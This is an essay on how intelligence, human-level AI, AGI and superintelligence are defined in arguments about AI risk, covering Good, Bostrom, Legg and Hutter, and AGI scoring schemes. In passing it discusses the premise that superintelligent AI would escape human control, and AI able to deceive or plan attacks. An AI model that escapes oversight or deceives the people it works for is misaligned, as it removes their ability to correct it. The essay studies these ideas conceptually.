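# Defining intelligence in arguments about AI risk: general problem-solving or human-level ability

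## What a definition of intelligence has to do in an argument about AI risk

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity usually include the claim that machines may become more intelligent than people. The meaning of this claim depends on the definition of intelligence, and authors have used two main ones. Some define intelligence by comparison with humans. Others define it as a general ability to solve problems or reach goals, without reference to humans.

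The statistician I. J. Good gave an early and still influential version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. No one did, but his definition is still in use. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned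 with AI risk, begins its account of the idea with Good's words.

Good's definition does not mention self-improvement. The explosion follows only because designing machines is one of the "intellectual activities" the definition covers, and it is the only one the inference uses. A machine that far surpassed everyone at chess, translation and theorem-proving would set off no explosion if it could not design machines. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines might set one off even if it wrote letters too badly to count as ultraintelligent in Good's sense. The other activities affect what the machine could do afterwards to help or harm people.

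Good also used the intelligence explosion to answer an objection from B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He treated human ability as a point on a scale that he expected machines to pass.

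### The argument most often discussed

Later authors added a claim about goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they call the standard argument from two premises. In plain terms it runs:

1. Superintelligent AI is possible, and it would escape human control.
2. Intelligence, at any level, can serve any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk to the existence of humanity.

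"Superintelligent" roughly means far better than people in virtually every cognitive domain. The usual argument for the first premise, which derives from Good's, is that AI reaches a roughly human level, improves itself or builds better successors, and so surpasses the people supervising it.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superb intellect could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.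 He adds that the thesis does not imply that any given combination would be easy to build.

Without the second premise, someone could accept that superintelligent AI would be beyond human control but reply that so intelligent a machine would also be morally good, so losing control of it need not be a disaster. Good's proviso about docility addresses the same point in his version, because his definition doesn't settle whether the machine would cooperate.

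### What psychologists measure

Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century, so their measures are an obvious place to look for a definition. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the modern test to Alfred Binet, who in 1905 gave children 30 short tasks such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. Binet compared each child's raw score with those of other children of the same age. When Lewis Terman adapted the test for American children, he had to revise it because the French age norms fitted them badly.

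The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern testers instead place each person on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, commonly a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 98 per cent of the reference group. An IQ is a rank within a human population, not an amount of intelligence, so it changes if the population changes. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites the Flynn effect, a rise in raw performance of between 5 and 25 points per generation, which requires test makers to recalculate the norms.

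A second concept, *g*, for general intelligence, underlies the scores. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on tests of spatial reasoning, memory and pattern-finding. Charles Spearman took these positive correlations as evidence of one general ability that contributes to all the others. Researchers can't observe *g* directly, so they infer it from the correlations across many people and then estimate an individual's *g* from that person's scores on a range of tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring, whose argument Chen recounts, held that each test draws on this common factor and on some special ability of its own. When scores from enough different tests are added together, the effects of the special abilities should roughly cancel out.

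These tests work well for people. Legg and Hutter report that the scores are stable over time and predict academic performance. Using the tests on machines causes problems.

An IQ score based on human norms means something different for a machine than for a person. Chen points out that a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large engineering advance and still look trivial on a scale built around the spread of human scores. Norms drawn from machines would be no better. Legg and Hutter observe that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and that the distribution would keep shifting as technology advances. An unchanged program would therefore lose points whenever someone released a better one. The test items are also a problem, because remembering digits and doing sums are hard enough to separate one person from another but trivial for a computer.

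*g* is difficult to apply to machines because the correlations behind it are a finding about humans. They allow a psychologist to infer from a person's good score on one set of puzzles that the person will probably do well on another. Chen notes that researchers have built AI systems specifically to solve IQ-test problems. A high score from one of these systems is no evidence of ability at anything else. Newer AI systems tend to score higher on IQ tests, but their training data may contain similar test material, so the rise could partly reflect exposure. To speak of *g* in machines, researchers would have to choose a population of machines and establish the correlations again there.

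### Definitions with and without humans in them

The definitions behind the tests might transfer even if the tests do not. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected most of them in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) and called the 53 from the dictionaries and the psychologists "mere black boxes containing human parts".

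One dictionary in the collection defines intelligence as the capacity to learn, reason and understand. Readers can apply this definition because they know what understanding looks like in a person. But it doesn't specify what understanding achieves, or how to recognise it in something built differently. Legg and Hutter make a similar complaint about Terman's definition, the ability to carry on abstract thinking. They think it only replaces the problem of defining intelligence with the problem of defining abstract thinking.

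Yudkowsky objects to IQ by analogy with flight. He imagines the Wright brothers working from a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon, with marks for wingspan and manoeuvrability. The test might have ranked pigeons well enough, but the brothers needed a quantity like aerodynamic lift, which applies to both pigeons and aeroplanes and lets an engineer calculate how far a design is from leaving the ground. Legg and Hutter similarly wanted one measure that would cover people, dogs, robots and programs with no body, because machines can have senses, bodies and surroundings quite unlike any human's.

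Yudkowsky's verdict on the 53 is too sweeping. The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence in 1937 as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and J. P. Das defined it as the ability to plan and structure behaviour "with an end in view". Neither definition is obviously specific to humans. Legg and Hutter drew their own definition, which concerns achieving goals in many environments, from ten given by psychologists and their professional association. At least one of the AI researchers' definitions, meanwhile, does refer to humans in its fuller form. The collection quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its environment, but it omits the opening of their sentence. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) quotes more of it, including their statement that they mean "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action".

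It is therefore more useful to sort definitions by whether they refer to humans than by profession. A *human-referenced* definition mentions human abilities, tasks or performance, as Good's does. A *human-free* definition mentions only goals, problems, environments and resources. Good knew of both kinds, since elsewhere in his paper he remarks that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, which is a human-free definition. He did not base his argument for an intelligence explosion on that definition. It would have supported the argument less directly, because a system could adapt well to new circumstances and still be poor at designing machines.

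### Tests for a definition

Asking which of these definitions is true achieves little. Wang separates a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which someone adopts for a purpose. He thinks the dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That definition helps a journal editor decide whether a paper belongs in the journal, but a research project based on it would be chaotic. Wang judges working definitions by four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who dealt with a similar confusion over "probability" in a 1950 book. Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He held that an explication can only be more or less satisfactory than its rivals, not right or wrong.

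The replacement should, first, be *similar* to the concept in ordinary use, though it need not match it everywhere. In Carnap's example, "fish" once included whales and seals, but a narrower concept that excludes them served zoologists better. Wang derives limits for definitions of intelligence. A definition should apply to a normal human being, or it would be about something else. It would be too narrow if it made non-human intelligence impossible, and too broad if an ordinary sorting program qualified. Chen's example of a definition that plainly fails is the time someone takes to run 100 metres.

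A definition is less *exact* if it uses "mind", "thinking" or "understanding" without defining them first. Chen also requires that words used to compare people and machines mean the same thing for both. "Memory" does not meet this requirement, since an engineer can add more of it to a computer but not to a person.

Carnap measured a concept's *fruitfulness* by how many general laws one can state with it. Wang and Chen adapt this criterion to different purposes. Wang wants a definition to guide people building AI systems by separating the features of human intelligence they must reproduce from those that do not matter. Chen wants to compare finished systems with people, so he asks whether researchers can test for the property at reasonable cost and whether better test results go with better performance in the real world. A definition could easily meet Wang's criterion but not Chen's.

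*Simplicity* comes last, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that do about equally well otherwise.

Chen applies all four criteria to Boring's well-known definition, that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. The definition is fairly exact, and it has been very fruitful for humans. But it leaves out infants, animals and anyone else who cannot take the test, and for machines the link between score and real-world ability is in doubt. It is also less simple than it looks, because an IQ is a weighted combination of many subtests, adjusted to other people's results. The four criteria can conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers weight them subjectively. Chen instead says that a definition should not be seriously deficient on any of them.

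An argument about risk also needs a definition that is fruitful for a particular purpose, letting people investigate whether each premise is true. Several definitions in the collection would make that harder. The psychologist Stoddard, for instance, included "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. Taken strictly, his definition counts against the sand-counting superintellect being intelligent, and so against the orthogonality thesis, before anyone has examined a machine. If intelligence is skill in pursuing whatever goal one has, the thesis is nearly true by definition. Under Boring's definition, it is easy to find out whether a machine outscores people on an IQ test, but the result has little bearing on whether people could control it. The meaning of "intelligence" also has to stay the same from one premise to the next, and Müller and Cannon object that it changes in the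 standard argument.

Good's definition makes the step to machine design easy to examine, because he stipulates that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities. It is harder to find out whether an actual machine meets the definition, because that depends on which other activities count as intellectual and whether the clever man it is compared with works alone or has colleagues.

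## Human-level intelligence and superintelligence as comparisons with people

"Human-level" is the most common term in the debate that describes AI by comparison with people. Applying it to an AI system requires choosing which people to compare the system with, on which tasks, and with what tools, time and money on each side. It also requires deciding whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them.

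An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose researchers give a group of people and an AI system the same three tasks, each marked out of 100. The people work alone for an hour. The system takes the tests twice, once under the same conditions and once with a day and a set of software tools.

| Task | Median adult | Median specialist | Best person | System, same terms | System, a day and tools |
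|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a contract | 40 | 75 | 95 | 78 | 85 |
| Finding the fault in a program | 5 | 70 | 95 | 75 | 97 |
| Learning an unfamiliar board game | 60 | 80 | 98 | 30 | 43 |
| Average | 35 | 75 | 96 | 61 | 75 |

On the same terms, the system's average is far above the median adult's and well below the specialists'. With a day and tools, its average equals the specialists'. If the researchers drop the board game because nobody pays for it, the system's average is higher than the specialists' even on the same terms, at 76.5 to 72.5. If they instead require it to match the median adult on every task, it is below human level under either set of conditions because it falls short on the game. With its tools, it also finds faults better than the best person alive.

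The specialists' column describes three people rather than one, because a good contract lawyer may be bad at programming. A system that matched all three would have the abilities of a small team.

### Which people, and on what terms

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind make most of these choices explicit in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad rather than narrow ability. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to test people and AI systems on the same tasks for each. Their human sample would be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They chose this group to include a wide range of people while still capturing the knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. Each system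 would get a profile showing what percentage of the sample it outperforms on each faculty.

They describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real proportion is higher, but it could reach a half only if people ranked in much the same order on every faculty. A system that is "median" in this sense therefore has a considerably more even profile than the median person.

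Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which would match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. They prefer this threshold to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Even a representative sample would probably miss some of the most able people.

They want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. But they would test an AI system whole, with whatever tools its makers have built in, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on that software, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Equal access to tools is also difficult to arrange, since psychologists usually restrict tools when they test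 people.

The form of a question can affect results as much as the tools available. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that AI models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A reader could fairly use the verbal result to judge reasoning, but would need the visual one to judge whether a model can read a diagram.

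A system with human-level ability may still differ from people in speed and cost. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed across all ten faculties but don't count it as a faculty itself, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. A system that fixes a fault in a minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours, though both might get the same marks for correctness. A machine that did an accountant's work perfectly at fifty times an accountant's salary would be at human level in ability, but firms would have little reason to buy it. Good likewise conceded in his reply to Bowden that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical.

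### The main definitions of AGI

For most of its history, the term AGI has been defined both with and without reference to humans. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Universal Intelligence*, independently coined the term in 2001 as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book describes AGI without mentioning humans, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve ones they did not know about when they were created.

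Most later definitions follow Gubrud in using people as the standard. The best known is in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, lists what this leaves open: which humans, which tasks count as economically valuable, and how to treat a system that outperforms people only for short periods. The set of tasks also changes over time, and a system's success at one kind of work could remove that work from the test. For example, a system that made translation almost free would reduce the market value of translation.

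In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a cruder economic definition, under which AGI is any AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a scale. They wanted to judge systems by what they can do rather than by how they do it, and by their potential rather than by whether anyone has deployed them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute sets out their six levels of performance:

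| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human |

A system can reach a level either narrowly or generally. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a narrow Virtuoso, and the leading language models of about 2024 as examples of general systems that were only Emerging. The comparison group changes from unskilled people at Level 1 to skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and then to everyone. Doing better than half of people can be very different from doing better than half of skilled people,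 as the programming row in the invented table shows, so a system could do better than nearly all adults at a task and still not be Competent at it.

The scale has six grades of performance but only two of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. CeSIA goes further and recommends statements such as "it outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks". The second percentage requires an agreed list of cognitive tasks, which nobody has. CeSIA puts chess at roughly 0.01 per cent of them, but that figure would change if openings, endgames and blindfold play were counted as separate tasks, or if all board games were counted as one.

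The label "AGI" alone gives little indication of the standard someone has in mind, so two people who predict AGI for the same year may be predicting quite different machines. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes three senses. In the weak sense, a general-purpose system performs at the level of an average person. In the partial sense, it does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. In the full sense, it does roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond expert level.

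### A score for human-level AI

Hendrycks and colleagues try to define the standard in enough detail to produce a numerical score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed by analysing which test results correlate. For each of ten broad abilities, they specify narrower ones and give example tasks, many adapted from tests for people. Each broad ability is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

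They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025:

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
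| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither kept learning after training. They lost anything a user taught them when the session ended. Developers partly make up for this by letting a model take in very long texts at once, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard that as a workaround that fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

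The score measures how much of an idealised human profile a system matches. GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't mean that it was as able as 57 per cent of people, or that 57 per cent of the work was done. Ability beyond the required level earns no extra points, so a system that is already superhuman in several respects can still score low. Khoja and Hiscott say that these models know far more than any human, but GPT-5 can get at most 10 points for knowledge. A score of 100 is a demanding standard for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as someone highly proficient who has mastered every tested area, not simply someone with a degree.

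Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90 per cent for speed and zero for long-term memory storage would get 9 of the 20 points available for the two, and he doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system could total 90 and still be crippled by amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. That advice is sound, but it loses some of the benefit of a single number, since it may not be obvious which of two profiles ranks higher.

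One clear advantage of the fixed list, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, is that the theory settles the ten areas before anyone tests a system, so a developer can't drop the ones its model fails. The paper also finds it ambiguous whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model might do a job perfectly on request but never start it unasked, whereas a well-educated adult notices that the job needs doing.

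Hendrycks and colleagues published no scores for later models, and in August 2026 their website still showed only these two. The 57 is therefore evidence about one model from 2025, not about AI today. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought long-term learning would require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

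### The claim that AI is already there

In *Nature* in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks claimed that human-level intelligence had already arrived. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues briefly dispute this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), and blame such claims on the number of conflicting definitions of AGI. They also reject the idea, which they attribute to Chen and co-authors, that language alone is enough for intelligence. As a counterexample, they cite a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

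The coffee test demands physical ability and the ability to cope with an unfamiliar place. The physical demand has little force as an objection here, since a paralysed person would fail the test and nobody would think them less intelligent for it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out of their definition for a similar reason. The second demand is a better objection. People routinely cope with unfamiliar places, and a system that could discuss kitchens fluently but not find its way around one would lack something that most definitions of general intelligence include.

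Part of the dispute is only about how much ability should count as AGI. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, the chatbots of about 2024 were already Emerging AGI, the lowest grade, so anyone who accepted that grade as enough could have declared AGI then. GPT-5 was still far from meeting the Hendrycks definition. But part of the dispute is factual. Researchers can test whether a given model can retain a skill for a month, and the result would count for or against the claim that the model is AGI on almost any account of what a human can do.

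### How wide is the human range?

AI could quickly go from worse than nearly everyone to better than everyone if the differences in ability between people are small compared with the range machines are progressing through. If those differences are large, machines would be better than some people and worse than others for years. Board games give the clearest evidence of how large the differences are, because a match has a winner.

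Chess programs took about thirty years to progress from poor human play to the best. Mac Hack beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a weak amateur, in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs can move through the top of the human range much faster. The Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

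Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are simply bad at chess, because the best programs now play far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human player. Human players may occupy only a narrow part of the possible range of chess skill, even though engineers took thirty years to get programs across it. That time also depended on how much money and computing power people put in, so it's a poor guide to how long machines would take to cross the human range in other fields, such as scientific research. The games do show that "human-level" covers a range of ability, and that the time machines take to cross that range can matter more than the date they enter it.

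### Bostrom's definition of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both CeSIA and Hendrycks and colleagues use his wording. Anyone applying the definition must first decide what several of its words mean.

"Greatly exceeds" rules out a machine slightly better than the best people, but doesn't specify how much better it must be. Percentiles can't specify this either, because they stop at the best person. CeSIA equates superintelligence with outperforming 100 per cent of humans on nearly 100 per cent of cognitive tasks, but a system could do that without greatly exceeding anyone, by scoring one point more than the best person on each task. Measuring the margin requires another scale. In chess, it could be how often the machine wins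 or how large a handicap it can give. It isn't clear what the scale would be for writing a constitution or running a company.

"The cognitive performance of humans" could refer to individuals or to people working together. A machine might outperform any individual physicist and still do less physics than all physicists working together with their laboratories, journals and computers. This distinction matters for the premise that superintelligent AI would escape human control, because the people trying to control it would not be working alone.

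"Virtually all" allows exceptions without limiting which ones, and an argument about risk depends on which domains are excepted as well as how few there are. A system that was bad at poetry could qualify without weakening the argument. But a system whose one weakness was designing machines could also qualify, and Good's intelligence explosion would not follow from its existence.

The phrase "domains of interest" excludes trivial tasks, such as memorising telephone directories, but someone has to decide which domains are of interest. If people decide, the definition depends on them both as the standard of performance and as judges of what is worth measuring. A risk analyst would probably pick strategy, persuasion, engineering and computer security, while an employer would pick other domains.

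Bostrom distinguished three forms superintelligence might take. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

The speed form counts as greatly exceeding human performance only if performance includes time. A person might reach in a century every conclusion that a machine a hundred times faster reached in a year. But in a contest to find and close a gap in a computer network, the slower party would lose even if it were no worse at the work. The collective form cannot be assessed without answering the question about groups, since its components might each be no cleverer than a person. In practice the forms could occur together.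 The bare baseline in *Keep the Future Human* is large numbers of AGIs that are each better than the top human experts, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

### Drexler's objection

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks that Good's and Bostrom's definitions conflate learning with competence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that we call children intelligent for learning quickly and experts intelligent for doing difficult things well. Learning and competence are so closely linked in people that one word can cover both without causing trouble. But a person could lose the ability to learn and remain competent. If a drug stopped a scientist from forming new long-term memories, the scientist could still solve problems brilliantly, and we would still recognise the intelligence.

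Drexler writes that separating learning from acting is standard practice in AI. Developers train a system and then release a fixed version, which can use what it has learned without learning more. A system can also learn from the experience of many copies at once, and developers can pass on the result as a download, without teaching or study. Definitions that compare machines with competent adults leave this out, so readers tend to picture a single mind that, like a person's, changes as it acts.

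Drexler is concerned with control. Someone who assumes that a competent system must also keep learning will expect any superintelligent system to change and therefore be hard to predict. If a system can be competent without continuing to learn, people could test one with superhuman skill at designing aircraft, for example, and then use it unchanged.

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which supports him on the separation. The scores support him less on Bostrom's definition, which is about performance and so does not, on its face, confuse the two. People confuse them when they reason from the definition. A defender of Bostrom could also say that learning is itself a domain of interest, so a superintelligence must normally be very good at it, although "virtually all" allows exceptions.

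Freezing each version also doesn't make the whole process of development stable. Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of AI research, so that systems improve quickly even though no single program rewrites itself. Freezing each version gives people a fixed system to examine before the next one, but how much this helps depends on how much time they have.

Others disagree about whether to define intelligence by what a system can do or by what it can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer learning, partly because it has a natural measure in how fast a system adapts to a new task, whereas a definition based on doing needs an ever-growing list of tests. They propose the term Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. CeSIA prefers doing, arguing that a system able to deceive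 or to plan an attack is dangerous however it acquired the ability. CeSIA's reason seems decisive for a system about to be released, but less so for forecasts, since what a system could learn in six months may matter more than what it can do today.

### Superintelligence in campaigns and bills

Campaigners and legislators have since written their own definitions, with thresholds that differ from Bostrom's. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It concerns AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition, but "all humans" makes it clearer that outperforming the average person is not enough, and "cognitive tasks" avoids the question of whose interest counts.

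The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, requires much less ability of artificial superintelligence, which need only match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. A system that met the Hendrycks standard for AGI would probably meet this part of the definition. The bill adds the conditions that the system can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, and that it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

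A regulator may reasonably want to cover such systems. But the last condition makes the definition poorly suited to testing the standard argument, whose first premise is that superintelligent AI would escape human control. If a system must be potentially uncontrollable to count as superintelligent, much of that premise is true by definition.

### Avoiding "human-level"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, mostly avoid the terms "human-level" and "AGI". In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that the terms could reasonably mean several things. Someone who calls AI generally intelligent might mean that it has whatever abilities allowed humans to build a civilisation, or that people now seriously argue about whether humans or AIs are smarter.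 They add that chess programs did not reach human level on an exact day, but had reached it by the time one could easily beat the world champion.

They keep the term "smarter-than-human", although it also compares AI with people. They use it for AI that has the generality that separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. Such AI may be only slightly better, and top humans may still beat it at a few tasks. They reserve "superintelligent" for AI so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete with it in any practically important domain. They think AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent.

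Their preference makes sense for a system far above the human range. To say that a machine matches people, one has to know exactly how capable people are, which depends on the tasks and tools chosen. A machine that beats the best specialists at everything, with the same tools and in the same time, is above human level whichever people one picks. Vagueness is therefore less of a problem for superintelligence than for human-level intelligence.

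It does not disappear, however, because "clearly better overall" still requires someone to choose the tasks and weigh wins against losses. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a fair comparison across a wide range of difficult tasks but do not say what would make it fair. Their judgement in mid-2025, that ChatGPT "feels generally dumber in some deep sense" than a human, is an impression rather than a measurement. The invented system in the table, given a day and its tools, is better than the best person at finding faults but loses to ordinary adults at a board game. Deciding whether it is smarter than a human overall is as hard as deciding whether it is at human level.

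## Solving arbitrary problems: intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without choosing a comparison group or a list of tasks. Their informal definition is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. They based this on ten definitions from psychology, which describe an individual dealing with something outside itself and imply that the individual can succeed or fail. The definitions also stress learning and adaptation, which an individual would not need if it knew its surroundings completely.

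Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. A statement they quote, signed by 52 experts, lists these abilities as parts of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition names no mental abilities, so a machine could be intelligent because of abilities that people lack. The definition also doesn't depend on how the machine gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, however inefficiently.

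"Achieve", "goals" and "wide range" are still vague, so Legg and Hutter replaced them with a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The *universal intelligence* of an agent π, written Υ (capital upsilon), is a weighted sum of how well the agent does in each environment μ, with smaller weights for more complex environments.

### The formula, term by term

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing if it is wrong. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation and the dollar is the reward.

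Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, compared with 25 cents for always guessing "none" or "two". If each coin landed heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads would come up in 64 per cent of rounds, and a good player would notice and switch to guessing "two".

Formally, an agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so a person pressing keys on a keyboard would qualify.

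*Reward.* Testers can explain a goal to a person but not to a dog, and they can't assume that a machine understands language. Legg and Hutter therefore express every goal through a reward, a number that is higher when the agent's situation is better, much as a trainer uses treats. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, which could mean winning at chess in one environment and getting out of a maze in another.

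The *expected value* V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. The total depends on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second is ahead, with 936 to the first agent's 900.

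Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate would produce a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

*The range of environments.* Legg and Hutter include every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, given unlimited time. An environment can involve chance if a computer could calculate the probabilities. Nobody could use a computer to test an agent in the environments they leave out, and most of those would be infinitely complex, with little for an agent to learn. They argue that this restriction probably does not exclude the real world, since no known law of physics is incomputable in the relevant sense.

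*Complexity.* There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight, or the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter base the weight of each environment μ on its *Kolmogorov complexity* K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results would print them.

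Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. An environment with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with K = 11 has a weight of 1/2,048.

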